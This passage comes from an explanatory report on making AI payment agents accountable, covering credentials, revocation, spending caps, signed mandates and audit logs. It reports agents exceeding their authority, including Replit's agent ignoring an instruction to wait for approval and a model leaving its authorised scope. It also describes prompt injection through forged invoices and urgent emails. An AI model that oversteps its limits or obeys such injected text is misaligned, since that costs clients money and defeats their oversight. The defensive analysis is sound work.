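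A credential can also disclose an agent's limitations to the party it deals with. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a patient portal with an ordinary password. The portal gives it the full records, including a video assessment, but the agent can only read text, so it bases its diagnosis on the rest. If the agent had presented a credential that listed this limitation, the portal could have sent the video to a person for review.

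Writing a limit into a credential does not enforce it. A bank that ignores a $5,000 limit may pay out $50,000. South and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme sometimes depends on the other party to apply the rules.

### Choosing who vouches for the agent

Login tokens are one of several ways to identify an agent. They differ mainly in whose word the bank has to take.

| Credential | Who vouches | Who can revoke it | Blockchain needed? |
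|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens from a login service | The login service for the user, and the user for the agent's authority | The user or the login service | No |
| W3C verifiable credentials | Any issuer that the recipient trusts, such as a bank or a company register | The issuer | No, but some systems use one |
| Workload certificates | The firm that runs the servers | That firm, often by not renewing them | No |
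| ERC-8004 registry entry | Nobody | No outside party; the owner can edit or transfer the entry | Yes |

Login tokens work with software that most companies already have, and that software has well-tested support for expiry and revocation. But they reduce privacy, because the login service takes part in every check and can see which other services the agent uses. Ordinary OAuth permissions are also crude. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a permission such as "email.send" does not specify the recipient or the task.

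Verifiable credentials avoid the central login service. An issuer signs a statement, the agent carries it, and the recipient checks the signature directly. The agent can reveal only part of what it carries, so it could prove that a registered company is responsible for it without showing which clients it works for. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, adopted version 2.0 of the format as a formal recommendation on 15 May 2025. Even so, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls their use by agents immature. Recipients still have to decide which issuers to trust, and revoking credentials remains an open problem.

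Workload certificates identify a running program, not a person. SPIFFE, the best-known standard for them, gives each program an identity that other programs can verify, usually through a short-lived certificate. The essay *AI Agent Security* recommends something similar for agents, most of which, according to the essay, still log in with their users' passwords. A workload certificate can show the bank that a request came from the provider's payment service, but not that the client approved it.

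A provider can combine several types of credential without a blockchain. For example, it could use workload certificates on its own servers, add the client's delegation token to each payment request, and use a verifiable credential from a company register to confirm its legal identity.

Login tokens are ahead of other credentials in practical use. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools, bases its authorisation rules on OAuth 2.1. Hadfield and colleagues held a workshop in August 2026 with 25 people from AI companies, universities, regulators and standards bodies. They concluded that existing and proposed standards would be enough to start with, without a new law or government body, but that this work was still at an early stage.

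### The open registry

ERC-8004 is the main attempt to do this on a blockchain. People from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed it in August 2025 (Singh, 2026). It is for agents whose owners have never dealt with each other and share no login service. One registry gives each agent a permanent number and a link to a file that describes it. Another collects reviews from clients, and a third is supposed to record independent checks of the agent's work.

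Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined every registration and review on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 until 13 May:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Share of reviewers flagged as probably fake | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
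| Share of reviewed agents with no reviews left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of manipulating a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the 173,000 entries are therefore placeholders. More than half of those on Ethereum never linked to a file. The researchers flagged reviewers for coordinated behavior, which may have caught some honest ones, but the shares are so high that such errors would hardly change the overall finding. The registry for independent checks had no confirmed deployment on the main networks.

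The reviews have a further weakness. The registry can report a plain average, and it accepts enormous positive or negative scores. To move an agent's average from *m* to a target *t* when it already has *n* reviews, an attacker submits a single review with the score

(*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews with an average of 99.9. One review of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero.

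The designers expected users to count only reviewers they trust, not to rely on the plain average. They also expected other companies to build services that rate the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that such services do not exist yet. An earlier text of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required the agent's signed permission for each review. The text noted that fake reviewers could still inflate ratings. The permission rule would hardly have improved the ratings, since it let agents choose their own reviewers.

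The registry's biggest gap for the supplier agent is that an entry doesn't have to lead to anyone who can pay. The entry proves that whoever controls a certain blockchain account also controls it, but the client would still have to find out which company controls that account.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves only that a payment request was signed with a particular private key. If a login service the bank trusts has linked that key to the supplier agent, the bank has good evidence that the request came from that agent, but it knows much less about how the agent decided to make the request.

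The bank can't tell which model made the decision, for instance. A provider could switch to a cheaper model and keep using the same key. One developer raised this in the public discussion of *ERC-8004*, pointing out that the agent's signature does not cover the model, although agents can behave very differently depending on which model they use.

The signature also doesn't reveal manipulation. Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice with a real supplier's logo and new bank details, and the client's list of suppliers contains names but no account numbers. The agent accepts the invoice, signs a $900 payment with the right key and stays within its limits, so every check succeeds and the fraudster receives the money. A signature also doesn't show that the client was wise to grant the authority. It is just as valid if a finance manager gave the agent access to the whole bank account because she was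 tired of approval requests. Blackburn and colleagues add that an agent can sign validly after its sponsor has lost the right to authorise payments, or for a payment that differs from the one a person approved. Signed spending mandates address the second of these problems.

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that aims to prove more. It checks the owner's biometric data before the agent starts and records on a blockchain which agent belongs to whom. When the agent's program runs, the system also produces a mathematical proof that exactly this program ran, without revealing its private data. A fingerprint of the program serves as the agent's identity, so a provider that secretly changed the code would fail the check. But if the program calls a rented model over the internet, the proof does not establish which model answered. An unaltered program can also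 still accept a forged invoice. Calling the supplier on a number the client already had would do more to stop this fraud than any proof about the software.

These gaps matter less for accountability than for prevention. If the client can trace the signature to the provider, it knows whom to ask, even if it never learns which model made the mistake.

### Stolen keys

Anyone who steals an agent's private key can sign as the agent, and the evidence then points to an innocent provider. An attacker can also copy a genuine agent ID and attach it to another agent. To prevent this, Chan and colleagues proposed signing the agent's output together with its ID. South and colleagues note that even a harmless change to the output, such as new formatting, then makes the signature invalid.

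Many OAuth tokens work for whoever holds them. It is safer to tie the token to a private key, so that the agent has to prove it holds the key each time it uses the token. It is safer still to keep the most valuable secrets, such as a bank password, from the agent entirely, so that it can't leak them if someone manipulates it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes systems in which an intermediary keeps the password or key, checks whether the agent has permission, and carries out the operation itself.

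A provider facing a $5,000 claim could also falsely say that someone stole its key, and the client would have a hard time proving otherwise. To avoid this dispute, the contract can make the provider responsible for everything signed with the key until it reports the theft.

### Chains of sub-agents

The supplier agent might send invoices to a document-reading agent from another company, which uses a translation agent from a third. *AI Agent Security* describes the danger that nobody in such a chain knows who made a decision. Each agent needs its own credential so that decisions can be traced, and none should be able to pass on more authority than it has.

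Tokens called macaroons make the second part possible. Suppose the supplier agent wants the document reader to see invoices but not make payments. It adds the restriction "read invoices only" to its token, computes a new signature from the old signature and the restriction, and passes on the token with only the new signature. The document reader can't recover the old signature from the new one, so it can add further restrictions but not remove this one.

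Plain-language requests need more care, because two agents may understand them differently. In an example from South and colleagues, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent replies with a precise description of the access it believes it has, such as read-only access to two columns of a transactions file. The user or the project-management agent approves this description, and it goes into the log.

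*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a formal result that a single unverifiable agent in a chain undermines the verification of every agent after it. A simpler protection for the client is an agreement that the provider answers for every agent it brings in. The provider can then decide whether the translation agent is worth the risk.

Revocation is also harder in a chain, because several clients may share the same document-reading agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a system that lets one client withdraw its permission without shutting out the others. VERA cancels a single link between two agents, and the shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one other independent chain of permissions supports it.

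### Slow revocation

An agent can keep acting after a manager revokes its permissions. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested a system with eight gateways between an agent and its tools, each with its own copy of the agent's permissions. Two relay servers passed on revocations, each to four of the gateways. The researchers then cut the connection between one relay and its gateways. This relay still received the revocation, stored it and reported success, but its gateways did not receive it and carried out 112 of the 225 calls that followed. With the connection intact, no calls got through.

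The researchers assigned exactly 112 calls to the four cut-off gateways, so that figure doesn't estimate how often revocation fails in practice. The experiment does show that a success message can be wrong. The same thing happened with a working agent that ran on the older model GPT-4.1 mini and chose its own next steps. It made 145 changes to files and databases after the faulty revocation, and none after the normal one. Liu and colleagues would call a revocation complete only once every gateway has confirmed it and nobody has observed any further effects during a set period.

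A short expiry time limits the damage, because a gateway that misses the revocation will still reject an expired token. If the supplier agent can send $500 a minute, a token that lasts an hour gives it time to spend the whole $5,000, whereas one that expires within five minutes of the revocation limits the loss to about $2,500. However, the agent has to renew its token constantly, and honest suppliers have to wait if the login service is down.

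Somebody also has to bear the loss from payments made in between. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that OAuth does not record how long the agent kept working after the revocation, and proposes logging this interval. The contract could then make the client responsible for payments before the revocation and the provider for any delay on its own servers. Without the log, both sides would have to guess how long the agent kept working.

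### Starting again under a new name

Revoking a credential stops the agent, but it punishes the provider only if getting a new identity is difficult or expensive. A provider could also run many identities at once and use some of them to praise the others, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack.

In 2002, John Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, proved how hard it is to prevent. His setting is a network of computers that know each other only through messages, with no central authority to confirm who is who. A computer can then test newcomers itself or rely on others to vouch for them, and both methods have limits:

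- It can give each newcomer a difficult puzzle. But an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member can solve ten puzzles and pass as ten members.
- If it does not test all newcomers at the same time, the attacker can reuse the same computer for one identity after another, without limit.
- If it accepts anyone whom *q* existing members vouch for, *q* colluding attackers can vouch for as many fake identities as they like.
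- If members test newcomers at different times, even a weak attacker can show a different identity to each group of *q* members. With 100 honest members and *q* = 5, this gives it 20 identities.

Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions. Every member would need nearly equal resources, and all of them would have to test all newcomers at the same time. Moving the register to a blockchain doesn't change this if anyone can still sign up, because a blockchain can prevent others from altering an entry but can't show that two entries belong to different companies. As *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes, a central authority would still have to make sure that each person or company gets only one identity, and Douceur gave no method for this.

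The economic argument is just as discouraging. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large group of players who repeatedly meet at random, sometimes make mistakes and can change their names at any time. If established players treated newcomers as well as they treat each other, a cheat could come back under a new name and lose nothing. Cooperation can survive if newcomers have to "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have built a good record. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement in their model achieves significantly more cooperation. Honest newcomers are treated poorly too, because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats.

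### Making an identity worth keeping

The most direct remedy is to require a verified person or company behind each agent and to attach the record to that party. A provider with a thousand copies of its agent then has one record, and replacing one copy with another does not clear it. However, in many countries anyone can quickly and cheaply set up a new company with a clean record, so a careful registry would also ask who owns each company.

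People can be held accountable for their agents without giving every website their name. This matters for privacy, because most people who use an agent for ordinary errands have done nothing wrong and may not want to be identified everywhere. Ford and Strauss argued in 2008 that bad behaviour online usually results from disposable identities, not from anonymity itself. They proposed "pseudonym parties", where people meet in person and each receives one online pseudonym. If all the parties take place at the same time, nobody can attend two and collect a second pseudonym. They therefore come close to the simultaneous test that Douceur thought impractical for computers.

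Hadfield and colleagues suggest a registry that would verify who is responsible for an agent and give the agent an identifier that works like a licence plate. Parties dealing with the agent would see only the identifier, and the registry would disclose the responsible party's name through a legal process if the agent caused harm. To protect privacy further, the identifiers would be "pairwise", which normally means that an agent shows a different one to each party. The proposal does not discuss a drawback of this. If a bank and a supplier see different identifiers, they can't compare their experiences, and a provider that cheats one can approach the other with a clean record. To prevent this, the registry would have to keep the record itself or refuse new identifiers to anyone with serious unresolved claims. It would then hold a great deal of information about everyone's agents, so it would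 matter a lot who runs it.

An entry fee can discourage people from opening many accounts without requiring them to identify themselves. The discussion site MetaFilter, for example, charged new members $5. A flat fee works poorly for payment agents, because $5 will not deter a provider that could disappear with a client's $5,000, and a $5,000 fee would keep out small honest firms as well as dishonest ones. A deposit is fairer because honest providers get it back.

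Clients can limit how much they entrust to newcomers without any registry. The client in the supplier example could start a new provider with $500 and raise the amount after several months of correct payments. This is a mild version of Friedman and Resnick's dues. It reduces what a new provider can lose or steal, but honest newcomers earn less and established firms face less competition. A fraudster can also behave well until the limit rises. With ERC-8004, owners can transfer their entries, so a fraudster might avoid the wait by buying an agent with good reviews.

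How much identification to require should depend on what the agent can do. People need identification to open a bank account but not to buy something with cash, and Hadfield and colleagues want requirements for agents to vary in the same way. A payment provider already has to give its name to sign contracts and receive its fees, so it loses little privacy by proving its legal identity. The client should insist on this proof and also keep only a small balance with the provider at first, because a registered company can still be new, careless or short of money. An agent that only reads public web pages poses much less risk, and requiring its owner to register would shut out hobbyists and people without identity documents for little benefit.

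## Setting limits on what the agent may do and spend

A client can know exactly who answers for an agent and still lose money through it. If the supplier agent can send the whole $5,000 before anyone checks the payment, one forged invoice can cost the client $5,000, and a credential only helps the client claim the money back afterwards. Scoped permissions reduce the amount at risk beforehand, which also helps if the provider can't pay a claim.

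### Why the limit belongs outside the model

The client could write "pay no more than $1,000 a month to new suppliers" into the agent's instructions. But the model receives this sentence as text, along with the invoices and emails that arrive during its work, and nothing guarantees that it will obey the instruction. In the toner experiment, one urgent message was usually enough to override the regulation, and Replit's agent ignored Lemkin's instruction to wait for approval. According to press reports in September 2026, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.1 Astra also did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

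A bank can enforce the same limit with software that adds each new payment to the month's total and refuses the payment if the new total would exceed $1,000. The software never reads the email, so urgent wording in it has no effect.

The check can sit in the tool that sends the payment, in a gateway between the agent and all its tools, or at the bank. An agent can bypass a check in the tool if it also has the bank password and can write its own code to log in. *A Signed Instruction Is Not Settlement* (Das, 2026) proposes testing whether a payment can skip a component. If it can, that component is not the one that settles payments. The paper is a proposal to the IETF, an internet standards body, and has no official standing.

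A gateway on the provider's servers restrains the model but not the provider, whose staff can raise the limit or turn off the gateway. The client should therefore set the spending limit at its own bank, where the provider can't change it. Emails and database changes don't pass through a bank, so they need a gateway, preferably one that the client controls.

### Drawing up the permissions

The client starts by listing everything the agent could do with the tools and passwords it has been given, which is often far more than the job requires. An ordinary login to the accounting system might allow the agent to delete invoices, export the customer list and change suppliers' bank details. The client then removes what the job does not need and sets limits on the rest:

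| Action | Permission for the supplier agent |
|---|---|
| Read invoices | One mailbox only |
| Pay an approved bank account | Up to $1,000 per payment and $5,000 in total, until 30 November |
| Pay any other account | Up to $1,000 a month for all such accounts together |
| Approve a new account | Finance manager only |
| Send emails | Only to suppliers' addresses on file, at most 50 a day |
| Delete invoices, export records, change passwords | None |

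What the job needs depends on how the agent does it. The agent could read invoices with software on the client's own servers, or send them to the document-reading company from the previous section. If the client only trims permissions after choosing the outside company, permission to send invoices out looks indispensable. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* therefore recommends comparing plans before granting anything. The agent should look for a plan *π* that does the job well enough and satisfies

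*A*(*π*) ⊆ *G*

where *A*(*π*) is the set of permissions the plan requires and *G* the set the client has already granted. If there is no such plan, the agent can ask for more.

The monthly cap on payments to new accounts is the most important line in the table, and a client could easily get it wrong. With only the limit of $1,000 per payment, the agent could send $1,000 to each of five new accounts and lose the entire $5,000. A separate cap for each payee would fail in the same way, because a fraudster can send invoices under five names. A single cap across all new accounts limits this loss to $1,000 a month, which also reduces the deposit the client should ask for.

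The approval has to apply to a bank account rather than a name. Otherwise, paying the forged invoice with a real supplier's logo and new bank details would count as paying an approved supplier. The cap has to cover all running copies of the agent together. If the cap resets on the first of each month, the agent can lose $1,000 on 30 November and another $1,000 on 1 December. A cap on any 30-day period avoids this.

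Irreversible steps usually require a person's approval. Bank transfers are hard to reverse, but if the finance manager had to approve every one, the agent would save the client little work. Blackburn and colleagues let the agent act alone within its limits and require a person's approval for a new payee, a changed destination, a higher amount or an irreversible payment method. The client in the example is more lenient with new accounts and requires approval for payments to them only above the cap. This suits a company that constantly receives small bills from new suppliers. A company with the same ten suppliers every month should set the cap at zero, so that every payment to a new account needs approval.

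The approval must cover one exact amount and account, or the agent could get it for one payment and use it for another. The manager also needs to see more than the supplier's name and the amount. Otherwise, she will approve the forged invoice as readily as the agent did.

Limits can also be lost between the manager's decision and the bank's check. Suppose she approves the cap, but the software turns her decision into a token that contains only "may make payments". The bank finds the token valid and pays $4,000 to a new account. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives a similar example, in which permission to send one summary to one person becomes general permission to send email. Every component works correctly on its own, so inspecting them one by one won't reveal the fault. The client can find it by setting up a test account and attempting a payment that should fail.

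### Capabilities and the confused deputy

These ideas are much older than AI agents. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates code, on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there, and the same folder contained the billing records. One customer told the compiler to save some output to the billing file. He had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

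The compiler was the confused deputy because it used its own authority to carry out someone else's request. An agent that reads invoices is in the same position. A fraudster has no access to the client's bank account, but can send an invoice asking the agent, which does have access, to pay from it.

A capability combines the name of a thing with the right to use it, which prevents the mistake Hardy described. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced the term in 1966. In a system with capabilities, the customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and he had none for the billing file.

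This works less well for AI agents. The compiler used whatever file it received, whereas an agent may hold several capabilities at once and choose between them after reading a stranger's email. The client can limit the damage by running separate copies for separate jobs. One copy reads the invoices and has no access to the bank, and another makes payments and has no access to the emails. The first copy could still pass a false amount to the second, so the bank's limits remain necessary.

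Capabilities also provide a way to pass on part of one's authority. Macaroons, the tokens with which the supplier agent restricted the document reader in the previous section, come from a 2014 paper by Birgisson and colleagues at Google. The service that issues the token has a secret key *k* and computes a chain of signatures:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, token number)

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "read invoices only")

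*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "until 30 November")

HMAC is a hash that also depends on a key, and each signature serves as the key for the next. Someone who holds only *s*₂ can therefore add a restriction but not remove one. The service, which knows *k*, recomputes the chain and checks whether the request satisfies every restriction. A restriction can also require proof from someone else, such as a token from the client's approval system showing that the finance manager agreed.

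*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* lists CAPMAS, a 2026 system that uses macaroons (signed tokens) between agents and chooses the permissions partly by their meaning. The signatures stop a sub-agent from gaining authority later, but they can't correct initial permissions that were too broad.

These tokens also don't keep a running total of spending. If an agent with $1,000 to spend gives two sub-agents a token for up to $1,000 each, both tokens satisfy the rule that authority may only shrink, but together the sub-agents can spend $2,000. To prevent this, somebody has to track total spending in one place.

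### Signed payment mandates

A mandate is a signed statement of what an agent may buy or pay. The best-known version is in Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025. The original design had three kinds of mandate. As *Agents of Commerce* explains, the intent mandate sets rules for a purchase, such as a top price, a time and the features of the item. The cart mandate records the actual purchase, and the payment mandate records the customer's authorisation to pay.

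The current version, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has only two kinds, a checkout mandate for what the agent buys and a payment mandate for the money. Each can be open or closed. An open mandate contains limits, as the intent mandate did, and a closed one contains an exact purchase or payment. An agent that works while the customer is away uses them like this:

1. The agent drafts the open mandates and includes its own public key, so that no other agent can use them.
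2. A screen controlled by ordinary software, with no AI model involved, shows the limits to the customer, who signs them.
3. The agent finds what it wants, and the merchant sends a signed offer with the items and the total.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for this offer, adds the offer's hash and signs them.
5. The firm that holds the customer's card details checks the signatures and the limits on payment, and issues a payment token.
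6. The merchant checks the limits on the purchase, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this offer.
7. The merchant and the processor send signed receipts.

AP2 requires all of these checks to run in deterministic code, even at a company that otherwise uses AI models to communicate. A merchant that is unsure whether an offer fits the customer's wishes can require the customer to come back and confirm it.

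The available limits suit the supplier agent fairly well. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes lists of permitted payees, a range for each payment, a total budget, payment dates and a rule for repeat payments, such as monthly and at most 12 times. AP2 has no built-in cap for payees outside the list, but developers can define new kinds of limit. The protocol was designed for shopping, and a payee entry has only an identifier, a name and perhaps a website, so the client would have to make sure that the identifier refers to a particular bank account.

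Mastercard announced a similar system, Verifiable Intent, on 5 March 2026, and developed it with Google, according to PPC Land's *Mastercard and Google's new trust layer could reshape how AI buys*. It is still a draft. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) describes a chain of three credentials, in which each names the key that must sign the next:

| Layer | Who signs it | What it contains | Valid for |
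|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The firm that issues the customer's credential | Email address, last four digits of the card, public key of the customer's device | About a year |
| 2 | The customer's device | The limits and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3 | The agent | The exact purchase, with one part for the payment network and one for the merchant | About 5 minutes |

The two parts of the third layer contain the same hash of the purchase, so an agent can't show the merchant one order and the network another. If the customer is present, they approve the final purchase directly, so the third layer is unnecessary. The second layer then lasts about 15 minutes.

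Software can check amounts, merchants and payees in this system, but brand, colour and size are only descriptions. If a customer asks for a tennis racket under $300 from a certain shop, the limits stop the agent from paying $400 or using another shop, but may not stop it from buying a racket the customer doesn't want.

Both systems provide evidence for disputes but leave others to resolve them and decide who bears a loss. In the supplier example, a mandate could show that the manager had permitted a payment to the fraudster's account, which might make it harder for the client to recover its money.

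### Replay and simultaneous use

A signed payment instruction is data, so someone can send it twice. An attacker might also change what the agent asks the bank to do while leaving the login signature intact. Das lists several such failures. For example, someone approves $50 but the bank receives an instruction for $5,000, or a used instruction is sent again through a second payment company. He proposes authorising one exact payment at a time. The client's system computes a hash of the amount, currency, payee, payment method and purpose. The bank recomputes the hash immediately before moving the money, and the authorisation then becomes invalid. In his example, the authorisation expires after ten seconds.

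The amounts 150 and 150.00 have different hashes, so both sides must write amounts in the same format before hashing them. AP2's documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the range for a payment in whole cents, but one example gives a maximum of 100.50 and the budget example gives 1000.00. If one program writes a $1,000 budget as 100,000 cents and another reads that number as dollars, the agent can spend $100,000.

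Simultaneous payments can exceed a cap even when no one is attacking the system. Suppose the supplier agent has already paid $400 to new accounts this month, and two copies of it request $500 each at the same moment. The bank's software checks the total separately for each request, finds $600 available both times and approves both payments. This brings the total to $1,400, over the $1,000 cap. Blackburn and colleagues and *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* both propose that the software check the remaining allowance and reserve the money in a single step that nothing can interrupt. One request then reserves $500, and the other fails because only $100 remains.

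AP2 prohibits the shopping agent from presenting an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection. This rule is a weak safeguard on its own, because AP2 also treats the agent as a potential attacker. For budgets, AP2 also requires tracking the total of past payments, which protects the customer better as long as there is only one total. An agent may be able to spend the budget twice if it can use the same mandate with two payment firms that each keep their own count.

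Lost replies cause similar trouble. The agent sends $500, gets no reply and tries again, although the first payment went through. A conventional program would repeat the request with the same reference number, and the bank would recognise it. An agent may instead send two payments of $250 or use another tool, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* warns, and the bank would treat these as new payments. For supplier bills, the client's gateway can solve this by keeping one total per invoice, whatever tool the agent uses. The money should also stay reserved until the bank confirms whether the payment went through. That may delay payment to an honest new supplier, but releasing the money too early could let the agent exceed the cap.

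All of this works with ordinary signatures and a database at the bank or the client. Permissions don't need a blockchain.

### Tests of permission systems

Researchers usually test permission systems with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. AgentDojo, a common benchmark from 2024, has 97 tasks, some of them in online banking, and 629 test cases that combine tasks with attacks. A useful defence blocks the attacks and still lets the agent finish the tasks.

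Progent, by Shi, He and colleagues, checks every tool call against rules about the tool and its inputs, such as which accounts may receive a payment. In 2025 its developers reported that it reduced attack success rates to 0% on AgentDojo and two other benchmarks while preserving the agents' usefulness. A model can also write the rules for each task. Progent requires approval before the rules become more permissive, because an attacker could otherwise try to manipulate the model into changing them.

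MiniScope, also from 2025, works more like the permissions on a phone. It determines the smallest set of permissions that covers the agent's planned calls and asks the user to grant them. In tests with tasks based on ten popular applications, it added 1% to 6% to the running time. That figure doesn't measure how many attacks MiniScope would stop, so it can't be compared with Progent's.

CaMeL shows more clearly that protecting an agent can reduce the number of tasks it completes. One model plans the task from the user's request alone, and a separate model without access to tools reads the untrusted documents. Software tracks where each piece of data came from and applies the rules before every tool call. Debenedetti and colleagues reported in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, about one-twelfth fewer than the 84% completed by an unprotected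 system.

The models in these tests are old, but that affects the attack results less than usual, because a rule outside the model blocks a forbidden call whichever model makes it. Progent's 0% means only that none of the benchmark's attacks succeeded. An email could still persuade the agent to pay an approved supplier twice without breaking any rule.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* also describes newer systems that would suit the supplier agent. ToolFence checks where important inputs come from, so a rule could accept an account number from the approved list and reject one from an email. VIGIL checks the order of events, so a rule could forbid a first payment until the payee check is done. ZTAC identifies the actual object behind a name before granting access, which is the same precaution as approving bank accounts instead of supplier names.

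Counting successful attacks also misses permissions that an agent has but doesn't use during the test. The supplier agent might pass every test while holding a password that lets it delete all the client's invoices. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* therefore recommends also measuring which forbidden actions remain possible, and deliberately introducing lost replies, simultaneous requests and revoked permissions during testing.

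### Losses within the limits

The agent can still pay the wrong amount to the right supplier, or send one approved supplier's payment to another. Das makes the same point about agents with permission to pay approved vendors. These mistakes can add up to $5,000, but the client knows who has the money and can usually ask for it back. A fraudster who persuades the finance manager to approve his account is more dangerous, since the $1,000 cap doesn't apply to him either. Tighter limits on payments to new accounts make a place on the approved list more valuable to a fraudster.

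A spending cap doesn't protect data. Invoices reveal prices, customers and bank details, and an agent that can read them may pass them on in any message it has permission to send. Even the reference line of a bank transfer could carry a little confidential text. The client can restrict the recipients and deny email access to the copy of the agent that reads confidential files. Withdrawing the agent's permissions won't recover information that has already reached an outsider.

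Harm can also build up from small acts. The monthly cap stops $10 payments to new accounts once they add up to $1,000, but only the limit on emails would stop the agent from sending the same supplier reminders all day. Losses can also add up across clients, where no single client can see the total. If the provider has 200 clients with the same cap, a single fraud could take $1,000 from each, or $200,000 altogether. The provider in the earlier example had exactly that much in the bank, so it could just about repay everyone.

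### Widening and withdrawing authority

A client can also reward careful providers and punish careless ones by changing an agent's permissions in response to its record. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes doing this by assigning each agent to a tier with a maximum budget. The tier depends on the agent's lowest score on three tests, which measure how well it follows constraints, resists invented information and responds to ethical objections. An agent loses its certification if its model changes in any way, or if it fails a spot check and its new score is too low for its tier.

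Scores also lose value with time:

*effective score* = *e*^(−*λt*) × *certified score*

Here *t* is the time since the last full test and *λ* sets the rate of decline. Suppose an agent scores 0.90 and its tier requires 0.80. If *λ* is 0.02 per month, the agent drops out of the tier after about six months unless it passes a new test. The exact formula matters little, and a fixed expiry date would be easier to understand.

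Baxi proves that the tiers limit an agent's "economic exposure", but he defines this as the sum of the penalties in its contracts. If the penalty for a bad payment is $500 and the client loses $5,000, the proof covers only the $500. The case for the three tests also rests largely on Baxi's own earlier experiments with conversations, which may not predict how well an agent checks suppliers.

A client can use a simpler version based on actual payments. The client might raise the cap on new accounts from $1,000 to $2,000 after several months without a problem, and lower it to zero if the provider skips a check. Only first payments to new accounts should count towards the increase, because hundreds of routine payments to old suppliers are little evidence of how well the provider checks new payees. This evidence accumulates slowly. If 60 first payments have all gone well, the true error rate could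 still be close to 5%, by a common rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials, at 95% confidence).

Lowering the cap protects the client at once, but it costs the provider nothing if the $500 monthly fee stays the same. The contract could halve the fee for three months after a skipped check, since the client's staff would have to do more of the work. The provider would then lose $750. Skipping the checks saves it $300, so this penalty deters it if the client has more than a 40% chance of finding out. The client can't tell from the payments alone whether the provider skipped a check, because a careful check can miss a fraudster and an unchecked supplier may be honest.

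## Recording the agent's actions so that a breach can be proved

Escrow, deposits and insurance pay out only after somebody establishes whether the agent did the work or the provider broke a promise. The client's bank statement alone can't prove, for example, that the provider skipped a payee check. The main evidence is the execution record, a log of the agent's tool calls, their inputs and results, and the approvals the agent received. How much it can prove depends on how the promise is worded and who wrote the record.

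### Promises a program can check

A program can check whether an agent kept the promise "pay only suppliers on the approved list". It compares the account number in each payment with the list, and anyone who runs it on the same log gets the same answer. Checking the promise "choose a good supplier" takes judgement, and two sensible people might disagree about the result. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) similarly contrasts software, which programs can test automatically, with legal work, which only a qualified lawyer can assess.

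The parties can often turn part of a judgement into a rule that a program can check. They might replace "choose a good supplier" with "get three quotes, and ask the finance manager before accepting any quote more than 10% above the cheapest". The program still can't tell whether the three quotes came from serious firms.

Even a checkable promise can't be verified if the log omits a detail needed to check it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that a rule becomes undecidable when none of the relevant entries contains a field the rule needs. If the supplier agent's log has names and amounts but no account numbers, nobody can use it to tell whether the money went to approved accounts, even if it lists thousands of payments.

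To avoid arguments later, Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends settling four things before anyone looks at the records. For the payee checks, they might be:

| What to settle | Supplier agent |
|---|---|
| The promise | Before the first payment to a new account, the provider phones the supplier on a number from an independent source |
| Actions and period | All first payments to new accounts, 1 to 30 November 2026 |
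| Records and who writes them | Payments (the bank), calls (the phone company), the agent's log (the provider) |
| Decision rule | The provider broke the promise if the bank shows a first payment and the phone company shows no earlier call |

An examiner can then find that the records contradict the claim that the provider kept its promise, support it, or are not enough to decide it. Supporting the claim takes evidence about every new payee, but one unchecked payment is enough to contradict it. This helps a client who wants to collect a deposit, since the client needs to prove only one breach.

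A skipped check leaves no trace, so the client has to show that no call took place, and a phone log with gaps can't show that. If the provider instead promises to send the client a record of each call before paying, the client only has to show that the record never arrived.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a way to avoid such disputes. With each tool call, the agent supplies a mathematical proof that the call respects the contract, and software outside the agent refuses any call whose proof fails. This is a strict kind of permission, and it works only for terms that a program can check completely.

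### A promise with money behind it

The verifiable agent insurance of Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues is the most detailed design for proving a breach and paying for it. It is closer to a deposit than to insurance, because the provider backs its own promises and no insurer takes on the risk.

Each promise has a program *φ* that reads the execution record *T* and applies settings *θ*:

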